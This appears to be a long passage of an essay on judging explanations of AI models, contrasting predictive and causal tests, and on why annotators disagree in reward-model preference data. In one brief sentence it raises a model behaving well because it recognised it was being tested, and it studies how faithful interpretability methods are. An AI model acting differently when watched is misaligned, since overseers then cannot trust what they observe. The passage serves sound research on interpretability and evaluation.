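A false explanation can pass even a fair test. "The model flags comments that contain insults" would predict most of the moderation model's decisions, because most of the comments it flags for beginning with "You are" contain insults. Defenders of this view can reply that the test needs better inputs, such as "You are great at this game", for which the two explanations predict different decisions. But someone has to think of "You are" as a rival explanation before choosing that comment, and a random sample may contain few like it.

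Mayne and colleagues provide a way to see how serious this is. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The substitutes were slightly less helpful. For the Qwen 3 models, for example, the normalised gain was 34.2% with their own explanations and 31.2% with the substitutes. The researchers take the gap, which appeared in all five model families, as a sign that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. (In the August study, Karvonen and colleagues looked for such knowledge in a different way and found none.)

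The substitutes kept between 88% and 95% of the gain, although the models that wrote them had no access to the workings of the model in question. This seems more important than what they lost. Similarly, in the June study, Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by 18. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from being given a sensible reason for the answer, which works because different models often decide on similar grounds. An explanation may also simply make the predictor less likely to expect the answer to change. Without explanations, the five predictors in the February study wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. With explanations, they did so in 12% to 20%.

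For features, Chen cites earlier research in which a description predicted a unit's activity well but missed its causal role in the network. Chen also cites studies in which features from networks with random weights scored nearly as well on tests of such predictions as features from trained networks. A description can therefore predict a feature's activity accurately even when the network has learned nothing or does not use the feature.

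A defender can accept all this and limit the claim to behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour, not about internal computation, and that may be all a moderator needs to anticipate false alarms. But they also point out that anyone who can run the model on the changed input doesn't need a prediction. Explanations are most valuable when no such check is possible, such as when researchers want to know whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test. Correct predictions in checkable cases are only indirect evidence that an explanation is right in uncheckable ones, where it may matter a great deal whether it identifies the real cause. Researchers test for the real cause by intervening inside the model.

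### Whose predictions count

A gain depends on the predictor as well as the explanation. The table shows how each of the five predictors in the February study performed, averaged over the models they predicted.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
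| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

The two strongest predictors gained least from the explanations, even after normalisation, presumably because they could already work out much of the information that the others got from them. A low gain can therefore mean either that an explanation is poor or that the predictor didn't need it.

A good explanation can also look useless because the predictor lacks other knowledge. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The predictor then has to guess whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation shows clearly that the model compares weights, but the predictor also needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Keeping the changed inputs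 close to the original reduces this problem.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the gains themselves. The five predictors largely agreed on which of the 18 models gave the most helpful explanations, with an agreement score of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. But predictors don't always agree. In the August study, the same explanations helped weak predictors and hurt strong ones. On this view, those explanations can't be called correct or incorrect without specifying a predictor.

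Models also cannot simply stand in for people. In the January study, model predictors and volunteers gave the same answer only about 60% of the time, on questions where random guesses would agree half the time. Researchers who want to know whether an explanation will help moderators need to test it on moderators, and report how well moderators predict the model without the explanation. This makes people part of the standard again, but in a different role from annotators, because running the model shows whether a moderator's prediction is wrong.

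## The view that a correct explanation names causes inside the model

On this view, an explanation of a model's output is correct when it identifies what inside the model produced that output. Researchers can test such an explanation by changing the proposed cause. If the moderation model flagged "You are sick at this game" because of a feature that responds to "You are", then switching the feature off should remove the flag, and switching it on for a harmless comment should make a flag more likely. If these changes don't happen, the explanation is wrong about the cause, even if it sounds sensible and predicts the model's answers well.

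A good predictor need not be a cause. Ice cream sales are higher on days with more shark attacks because hot weather increases both, but keeping sharks away from the beach would not affect sales. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this example to show that a purely statistical explanation leaves out causes. (Mechanistic interpretability is research into the computations inside neural networks.) They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the steps inside the model. For example, two pupils may both answer 6 when asked for 1 + 2 + 3, though one adds from the left and the other from the right. The explanation "she added 1 and 2 first" predicts both pupils' answers, but it correctly describes only the pupil who added from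 the left.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt three conditions that Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that activations represent a property such as "an insult is present". The activations must carry information about the property. The model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task. And it must be possible to mislead the model, for example by copying activations from an insulting comment into the processing of a friendly one. Human labels can help establish the first condition, but the other two require interventions.

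Neural networks are unusually well suited to such experiments because researchers can read every number in a network, change any of them and repeat the run exactly. Neuroscientists cannot do this with a brain. Engineers who know the cause of a model's behavior can also tell which part to repair.

### Information that the model does not use

A probe trained on human labels can find information that the model ignores. Early critics of probes had a more basic worry, that the probe might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. For example, a probe trained to pick out nouns could memorise which words are nouns.

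John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for whether a probe is memorising its labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label, so that "game" might always be a 7 and "sick" always a 3. The network was not trained on these labels, so a probe that learns them must be memorising. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the random one has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy reveals little about the network.

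Selectivity doesn't show whether the network uses the information a probe finds. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested this in 2021 with amnesic probing, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. They used a probe to find the directions in a model's activations that carried a property, removed those directions, and measured how much the model's performance changed. How easily a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model's performance depended on it. However, the removal can miss a second copy of the information, which the model can still use. It can also remove other information, in which case performance may drop for an unrelated reason.

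Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a probe could read from a model's activations and what those activations caused. They trained an image model to count up to ten black shapes on a grid, which it did perfectly. In its final layers, a probe could read the total from the activations at a single shape's position with over 90% accuracy. But copying those activations from an image with two shapes into the model's run on an image with one did not change its answer. In the middle layers, the probe read the total poorly, yet copying the activations of a shape that was in both images changed the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers were still passing the count to the part of the model that gives the answer, and that by the final layers this part no longer needed it. They call this account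 preliminary and tested 20 pairs of images on one small model.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the same gap in the language model Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to answer deceptively about true and false statements on topics such as cities and chemical symbols, and examined a published probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the model's activations. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to the feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists. This was far more than the two or three expected by chance, but still made the probe only weak evidence of what the model used.

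The researchers then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe's own reading shifted much more when the probe-only features were removed.

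The gap was smaller in the follow-up checks. Over five repetitions, the averages were 10.5% for the shared features and 5.9% for the probe-only ones. On statements that the researchers had not used for the rankings, they were 12.2% and 8.5%. The comparison also favours the shared features, since the researchers chose them partly because the model's answer was sensitive to them. The more important result is that many features that strongly influenced the probe had little influence on the model. Someone who used the probe alone to identify the causes of the model's answers would have chosen many of the wrong features.

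### Swapping one step of a computation

Removing a part shows that the model needed it, but not what the part was for. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use a more informative test called an interchange intervention, which replaces a part's activations with those from another input. Their simplest example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that one part of it, L, stores the sum of the first two numbers, and that later layers add the third. The test has four steps:

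1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It answers 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at L. If the hypothesis is right, they stand for 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but insert the recorded activations at L.
4. Compare the answer with the one that the hypothesis predicts, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 would support the hypothesis about L but not establish it. Each number in the second input is 3 larger than its counterpart in the first, so the swap would also produce 12 if L stored the sum of any other two numbers. The table shows what the network would output after the swap under several hypotheses, and how a different second input distinguishes them.

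| What L passes on to later layers | Answer with L from (4, 5, 6) | Answer with L from (4, 9, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first and second numbers | 12 | 16 |
| Sum of the second and third numbers | 12 | 15 |
| Sum of the first and third numbers | 12 | 11 |
| The first number only | 9 | 9 |
| Sum of all three | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network to match the hypothesis for every pair of inputs. If it does, and the part that is supposed to store the third number passes the same test, they say that the simple procedure, which adds two numbers and then adds the third, is a causal abstraction of the network. The procedure leaves out most of the network's detail but correctly describes what happens when the procedure's own steps are changed. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a later statement of the theory, this framework also covers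 mediation analysis, a common way of measuring how much of an input's effect passes through a particular part.

Real networks seldom match a hypothesis every time, so researchers report the share of swaps that come out as predicted:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps where the network's answer matches the hypothesis / all swaps

A high score can be misleading if the hypothesis predicts that most swaps will change nothing. Suppose it predicts no change in 80 of 100 swaps, but the part being tested has no effect on the network. The network's answer never changes, so the part scores 80%. Geiger and colleagues deal with this by focusing on swaps that should change the answer, where this part would score zero.

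The researchers applied the test to BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". A natural procedure would work out how the phrases at the end of the two sentences are related, then combine this with the rest. Probes found information about that relation in nearly every location examined, and correcting for selectivity made no real difference. Swaps showed that the model used the information in only a few of those locations. Even there, the procedure fitted only some of the 1,000 sentence pairs.

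### Necessity and sufficiency

A cause can be necessary for an output, sufficient for it, or both. The highlighted words in a comment are necessary if deleting them removes the flag, and sufficient if deleting everything else does not. In the gaming comment, "You are" was largely necessary. If those two words alone gave almost as high a probability of "abusive" as the full comment, they would be nearly sufficient too.

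Tests of necessity and sufficiency can disagree. Suppose a moderation model flags any comment that begins with "You are" and any comment that contains "pathetic". Either phrase is enough to get "You are pathetic" flagged, so deleting one leaves the flag in place. An explanation that names only "pathetic" would therefore pass a test of sufficiency but fail a test of necessity. The opposite happens when a model flags a comment only if two phrases appear together, because deleting either one removes the flag but neither triggers it alone. Researchers who report only one of these scores can miss a real cause or mistake part of a cause for the whole.

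The same problem can arise inside a network. If two parts carry the same information, switching off one may change nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that that part plays no role. Switching off both would reveal the backup, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of parts.

### Models and images with known causes

If people build a model's mechanism themselves, they can test whether an explanation method recovers it. Geiger and colleagues designed a small network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output, so the probe's success is a false positive. Engineers can also translate a short program directly into a network's weights, or train a network with a penalty whenever a swap fails to have the effect that a chosen procedure predicts.

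A second approach is to control the images. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, generated 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, and the researchers can remove any of these parts and redraw the picture. Researchers often cover part of an ordinary photograph with a blank patch, and the model may react to the patch because it has never seen one. Hesse and colleagues avoided this by including birds with missing parts in the training images.

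The sufficiency test removes every part that an explanation does not mark as important and counts how often the model still predicts the same species. The necessity test removes the marked parts and counts how often the prediction changes. A further test correlates the importance an explanation gives each part with the effect of removing it.

Designing the images doesn't fully determine what a model uses. The 50 species are a small selection from 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so a few parts may be enough to identify a bird, and different sets may work equally well. A model that is almost always right must use at least one of those sets, but the design doesn't show which. Hesse and colleagues find out by removing parts and running the model. They put "ground-truth" in quotation marks when describing the resulting scores, because removing one part at a time assumes that each part contributes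 separately. If a model uses the tail only when the beak isn't visible, removing the tail alone will make the tail look irrelevant.

Tests on real photographs are harder to control. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an image editor to erase one object, such as a backpack, from each photograph, and checked whether models' written explanations mentioned the object when its removal changed their answers. Automatic filters accepted only 35.5% of the candidate edits on one dataset and 41.1% on the other. A manual check of 141 accepted cases found 124 with a correct edit and description. For comparison, the researchers ran photographs through the editor without removing anything, and this affected the answers less than removing an object did.

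The eight models' explanations did not reliably identify the objects that affected their answers. Some left out an object whose removal had shifted the answer considerably, and others mentioned an object that made little difference. Explanations that the models wrote after answering identified the influential objects better than reasoning they wrote beforehand. These findings can show that the backpack in the photograph affected the answer, but not how it did so inside the model.

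One objection to all constructed cases is that ordinary models may not resemble them. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, then looked for the stages of the sum. Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 they could find only the total. Between those layers, no simple account fitted well. "The first two numbers have been added" did better than the same claim about other pairs, but it predicted the results of only some swaps. If a trained model is this hard to explain on simple addition, a network built with clean stages is probably an easier test than most real ones.

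Constructed cases are still useful for ruling methods out. If a method can't recover a mechanism that its testers built into a model, there is little reason to trust it elsewhere. Passing such a test is only weak evidence that the method works on other models.

### Several accounts of one network

Pîslar and colleagues also tested the hypothesis that a layer stores the total of all three numbers. This hypothesis was perfectly accurate at every layer, including the early ones where no adding had taken place. The researchers had searched each layer for the set of directions that best fitted each hypothesis, and every layer had a set that carried everything the answer depended on. Swapping that set for the one from another input makes the network give the other input's answer, as the hypothesis predicts. The researchers call this account trivial because it treats the whole computation as a single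 step.

An account that explains nothing can thus get a perfect score. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also measure an account's strength, meaning the share of inputs for which it describes some intermediate step. They then combine accounts, using each one only for the inputs it fits. In a second task, GPT-2 evaluated logical expressions, for which there are at least two correct procedures. To evaluate "it is not the case that X is false and Y is true", one can work out the part after "not the case that" and reverse it, or rewrite the whole as "X is true or Y is false". Single accounts of an intermediate step fitted perfectly on less than half of the inputs, whereas one combination of two accounts did so on 88%. The combined explanation is more complicated, because it describes the model as doing different things for different inputs.

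Some rival accounts are harmless because they differ only in notation. For example, "L stores the sum of the first two numbers" and "L stores twice that sum, and later layers halve it" predict the same result for every swap. Other harmless rivals describe the same process in more or less detail, as "she drove to Paris" and "she took the motorway to Paris" do. The problem is rivals that disagree about which steps the network takes but pass all the same tests. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier work has shown that many procedures can fit the same network. A defender of the causal view can look for another swap for which the rivals predict different results. If there is none, the defender should claim only what the remaining accounts have in common.

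### Mappings that can fit anything

Sutter and colleagues raise a more serious problem with how researchers match a hypothesis to a network. Researchers rarely know in advance where a network stores a quantity such as the sum of two numbers, and it may be spread over many units, so they learn a mapping from the activations to the steps of the hypothesis. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of arithmetic in the language model Llama, describes the usual method. Researchers leave the network unchanged and adjust which directions in the activations they swap until the swaps produce the predicted outputs as often as possible. These mappings are normally linear, so they can rotate the activations but not bend them.

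The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. Sutter and colleagues proved that without it, any procedure that solves a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves the same task. Their main assumptions are that no layer loses any information about the input, and that at every layer some pattern of activations would produce each possible output. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then recover the whole input from the activations, carry out the procedure itself, and write back activations that yield the required answer, so the researchers credit the network with computation done by the mapping.

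The problem also appears in practice, even in networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They tested the hypothesis that the model encodes the order of the names and uses it to choose between them. With a flexible mapping, the hypothesis reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights.

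This undermines an argument that Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow from the philosophy of science. The argument is that scientific theories make so many successful new predictions that it would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. They apply the same reasoning to an explanation that predicts a network's activations at every layer and still holds under intervention. But a perfect score on a random network is not a miracle if the mapping is flexible enough to guarantee it.

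But the argument depends on *new* predictions, and here the causal view has a good reply. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible mapping had low accuracy on sentences with names that were absent from its training data. Their theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. It is therefore reasonable to require tests on new names, although some of their flexible mappings did work on new examples that were more similar to the training data.

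Researchers can also use random networks as a baseline, just as Klotz and colleagues subtracted the scores of untrained autoencoders. If a hypothesis fits a random network as well as a trained one, its score is not evidence about what the trained network learned. Control tasks use the same idea, and Sutter and colleagues point out that the old debate about powerful probes has returned in a new form.

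The remaining reply is to allow only linear mappings. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear mappings rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, whereas a flexible mapping was almost perfect from the start. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the architecture of these models leads them to store information in a form that linear methods can read. But other studies have found information that is not stored linearly, which a linear mapping would miss. Linear mappings were also sometimes more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case and admit that they can't formally justify their leaning towards linear mappings.

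An interchange intervention tests an explanation and a chosen mapping together against the network. A high score is good evidence for the explanation when the researchers fixed the type of mapping beforehand, tested it on new kinds of input and showed that the same type of mapping fails on a random network.

### Human words for causes

Naming a cause still requires human words. Everyone agrees on what "the sum of the first two numbers" covers, but people can disagree about what counts as an "insult". To test whether a part of the moderation model represents insults, researchers have to swap its activations between insulting and harmless comments, so someone has to decide which comments are which.

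Human ideas also limit which hypotheses researchers think to test. Geiger and colleagues suggest taking hypotheses from linguistics and cognitive science, which study people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that every explanation depends on the concepts and aims of the person who wants it. They note that even sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, assume that features are linear and that few are active at once. They add that a model may depend on "alien concepts" that people can't understand. Research on mechanisms can succeed only if people can understand most of what matters inside a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that they can, but don't argue for it. If the conjecture is false, some correct explanations will be useless to a moderator.

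Defenders of this view answer that people choose what to call a part of the model, but the name doesn't affect what happens when researchers switch that part on. If a part is called "the insult detector" but copying its activations from insulting comments into friendly ones has no effect on whether the model flags them, the name is wrong, even if every annotator finds it convincing.

Researchers can also run the test when people disagree about the word. If players and non-players disagree about which comments are insulting, researchers can run the swaps once with each group's labels. The results may show that the model's internal category is closer to the players' use of the word, but they would not show that the players are right about what counts as an insult.

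## Whether disagreement is error, difference of view or absence of a view

If five annotators split three to two on whether a comment is abusive, someone may have misread it, or they may have different opinions about what counts as abuse. Some may also have no opinion and pick an answer because the task requires one. People who treat labels as evidence about a fact tend to assume error, and perspectivists tend to assume a difference of opinion. Neither approach clearly accounts for annotators with no opinion.

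The cause matters particularly for reward models, because developers usually train them without knowing why annotators disagreed.

### The same reward difference from three causes

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for turning comparisons into scores. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, it makes the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

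P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a is the reward for answer A and b is the reward for answer B. Suppose a player asks a chatbot why they keep losing. Answer A is short and kind, answer B is long and blunt, and 70% of annotators choose A. If the reward model is free to fit this pair, training will settle on the value of a − b for which the formula gives 0.7, which is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A 90/10 split would give 2.20, and an even split would give 0. Disagreement can therefore only shrink the difference between the rewards. If developers keep only the majority answer, the label records a win for A and omits the 70/30 split.

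At least three situations would produce the 70/30 split:

- Everyone prefers A, but each person picks the wrong answer 30% of the time, perhaps from haste.
- 70% of people firmly prefer A, and 30% firmly prefer B.
- 40% of people firmly prefer A, and the other 60% have no preference and choose at random. Half of those happen to pick A, which brings its share to 70%.

Suppose 70% of annotators choose answer A and 30% choose answer B. A chatbot that always gives A will please everyone if the split came from labeling mistakes, disappoint 30% of people if those who chose B firmly prefer it, and disappoint nobody if they have no preference. The reward difference between A and B is 0.85 in all three cases. Asking more people won't distinguish the cases, since 10,000 annotators would also split about 7,000 to 3,000.

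Asking the same people again helps distinguish error from a mix of firm preferences and no preference, provided they don't just recall their first answer. Someone who mistakenly picks the wrong one of two options 30% of the time gives the same answer twice with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If instead 40% of people have firm preferences and always repeat their answer, while 60% choose at random, the average probability of a repeated answer is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70.

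| Cause of the 70/30 split | A both times | One of each | B both times | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A but slips 30% of the time | 49% | 42% | 9% | 0.58 |
| 70% firmly prefer A, 30% firmly prefer B | 70% | 0% | 30% | 1.00 |
| 40% firmly prefer A, 60% choose at random | 55% | 30% | 15% | 0.70 |

Researchers who have only people's choices need repeated labels to tell these causes apart. Two rounds may not be enough, because in practice the causes mix. If about 82% of people preferred A, 18% preferred B and everyone mistakenly chose the option they didn't prefer 18% of the time, the split would again be 70/30 and self-agreement would again be 0.70. A third round would distinguish this mixture from random choice, but the difference would be small. About 10.5% of people would choose B all three times, compared with 7.5% if 60% were choosing at random.

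A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the need for repeats. Fang and colleagues study models that give each answer an average reward and also a spread, to allow for people who value the same answer differently:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((a − b) / √(s² + t²))

If judgements of each answer's quality follow a bell curve, a 70/30 split between two answers requires the difference between their averages, divided by the combined spread, to be about 0.52. A difference of 0.52 with a combined spread of 1 fits, and so does a difference of 5.2 with a combined spread of 10. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't settle which is right, but that two extra labels per answer, recording whether it clears a low bar and a high bar of quality, would. Even then, the spread wouldn't separate disagreement from mistakes, because it measures only how much the judgements vary.

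### Causes of disagreement in preference data

Opposing preferences are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators compared each pair of chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

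The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one pair, about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Other causes included formatting, taste in creative writing, unclear requests and different ways of refusing a request. A category called "errors" applied to 14% of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

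Xu, Santosh and Plank cite this study in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* as evidence that fewer than 25% of such disagreements are pure annotation error. But these "errors" are faults in the chatbots' answers, such as invented facts, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently. Overlooking a false statement is a mistake, but noticing it and still preferring the answer may not be. The scheme has no category for misclicks or inattention, so it can't show how often they occur.

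Zhang and colleagues also inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts, without asking the annotators for their reasons. When three of them categorised the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their kappas were just under 0.6. People may disagree about a pair because one text is much longer than the other, but some annotators may still have chosen at random. The study is good evidence that disputed pairs often leave room for different tastes, but much weaker evidence that the annotators had such tastes.

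It also shows that reward models handle these pairs even worse than the formula implies. The researchers tested whether a small reward difference could identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance, whether trained on majority labels or on every annotator's label. Models that predict a distribution of rewards did better, with top scores of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Even a model with a perfect score would only identify the disputed pairs, not explain why annotators disagreed.

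### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons

One way to find mistakes is to ask annotators whether they stand by what they wrote. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI*, using 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the first sentence of each pair implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 labels with reasons. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the labels and reasons for each pair, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

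The researchers count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own reason for it. In one pair, the first sentence says newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text says "5 or 6 cents, not $5", but later rejected that reason, presumably after noticing that a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one. Two other annotators accepted the reason, but the label still counts as an error because the annotator who gave it no longer did.

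Annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 reasons (89%). Counting each label once per sentence pair, 129 of 878 labels (about 15%) were errors. Removing them reduced disagreement but did not eliminate it. The average number of different labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50, and agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Alpha reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only reasons that most of the other annotators accepted, but that figure is less informative because dropping labels that other people reject is bound to increase agreement.

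These results are good evidence that error and legitimate variation occur together, even within a single item. The proportions may not apply elsewhere, because the researchers deliberately chose sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The method can also misclassify individual labels. Annotators reread their own reasons alongside everyone else's, so some may have changed their minds rather than noticed a mistake. An annotator who had no view at first may still find their own reason sensible a month later. Weber-Genzel and colleagues reduced that risk by offering "I don't know" as an answer, which annotators chose 331 times in the first round.

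### Stable differences between annotators

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to divide disagreement into its sources. They treat a label as a measurement that several things can influence:

Yᵢⱼₜ ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

Yᵢⱼₜ is the label annotator i gives item j on occasion t. μⱼ is the shared answer, and δᵢⱼ is the annotator's lasting difference from it, such as a stricter idea of what is offensive. The other three terms are sources of error. βⱼ is the difficulty of the item, ρᵢ is a habit the annotator brings to every item, and σᵢⱼₜ is momentary noise from tiredness or distraction. Dawid and Skene's method has no counterpart to δᵢⱼ.

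Chew and colleagues applied this framework to the VariErr data, using two definitions of error. When an error meant departing from the consensus, errors depended more on the item than on the annotator, with standard deviations on a logarithmic scale of 0.74 between items and 0.30 between annotators. When an error meant later rejecting one's own label, the annotator mattered more, with standard deviations of 0.05 between items and 1.19 between annotators. A typical annotator would reject about 7% of their own labels, one a standard deviation above average about 21%, and one a standard deviation below about 2%.

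Ambiguity also had opposite effects under the two definitions. It raised the odds of departing from the consensus ninefold, but lowered the odds of rejecting one's own label by about a third. People tended to stand by their answers on the items that divided them, as one would expect if they read the sentences differently. The researchers conclude from these results and a third analysis that stable individual differences describe the data better than a single shared truth does.

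The third analysis looked at who accepted whose reasons, and it gives that conclusion mixed support. Chew and colleagues had said that if annotators have their own truths, the differences between label authors, and between author–judge pairs, should be much larger than the differences between items. The variance was 0.94 between items, but only 0.02 between label authors and 0.23 between author–judge pairs. The largest variance, 1.16, was between judges, some of whom accepted more reasons than others, but a strict judge and a lenient one may read the sentences the same way. The rates at which annotators reject their own labels have the same weakness, because one who rejects many may have been careless at first or severe later on.

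These effects are also hard to separate with only four annotators. Chew and colleagues call their diagnostic "evidence toward, not a proof of" human label variation. They note that two annotators may accept each other's reasons because both use the same shortcut, such as relying on words that appear in both sentences.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, used the same data to train a classifier to tell which of the four annotators had written a label and its reason, after removing much of the influence of the sentences being labelled. It was right 57% of the time from a single annotation and 96% of the time from the average of 50, where guessing would give 25%. This is further evidence that the annotators have stable individual habits, but those may be habits of style. One annotator, for example, wrote longer explanations than the rest, which would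 help the classifier identify that person even if all four held the same views.

Evidence from larger groups suggests that differences of view are real but modest. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate 150 requests to an AI model for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. People who had experienced more toxic behaviour online gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. Traits like these explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, while features of the requests explained 27%. Each person rated each request once, so the remaining variation could be personal opinion, noise or both.

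### Annotators without a view

Survey researchers have studied answers without opinions since the 1960s. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially unrelated answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference datasets contain them too. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a chatbot with a reward model.)

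They distinguish non-attitudes, which carry no information about what a person cares about, from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference carries some of that information but may change if the question is worded differently.

In PRISM, the feedback dataset with the question about South Africa's president, some people rated the same answer from the same model more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which these repeat ratings were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.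 In four more, the annotator seemed confused about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

This shows that some ratings are too unstable to treat as firm preferences, but the classification depends partly on the researchers' judgment. They treated inconsistency as a non-attitude when they could not think of a plausible preference about the content, as with greetings. A moving slider or a lapse of attention would produce the same inconsistency. The researchers also selected only inconsistent cases, so the 44 don't show how common non-attitudes are. The paper's estimates of inconsistency in PRISM range from 20% of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges in the main analysis to 55% of about 44,000 in a robustness check.

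PluriHarms has no exact repeats of a request, so the researchers compared each person's ratings of requests they had judged equivalent. In 17% of these comparisons, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The two requests' average ratings were 80 and 65, so people may have noticed a difference in meaning that the researchers had dismissed. Two questions about finding weaknesses in software are stronger evidence of error, because their average ratings were almost identical, at 48 and 49, yet 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart.

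Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators would reverse the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. They found that the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher than the rest.

The 18.6% is hard to match to the details of the experiment, but it seems to combine two results. Li and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing from only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and drawing from only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28, or almost 18.7%. Splitting the annotators into halves at random would also change some verdicts, because the researchers deliberately chose many borderline requests.

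A more serious problem is how the experiment measures consistency. For each annotator and theme, such as child harm or privacy, the researchers calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance in random sets of the same annotator's ratings

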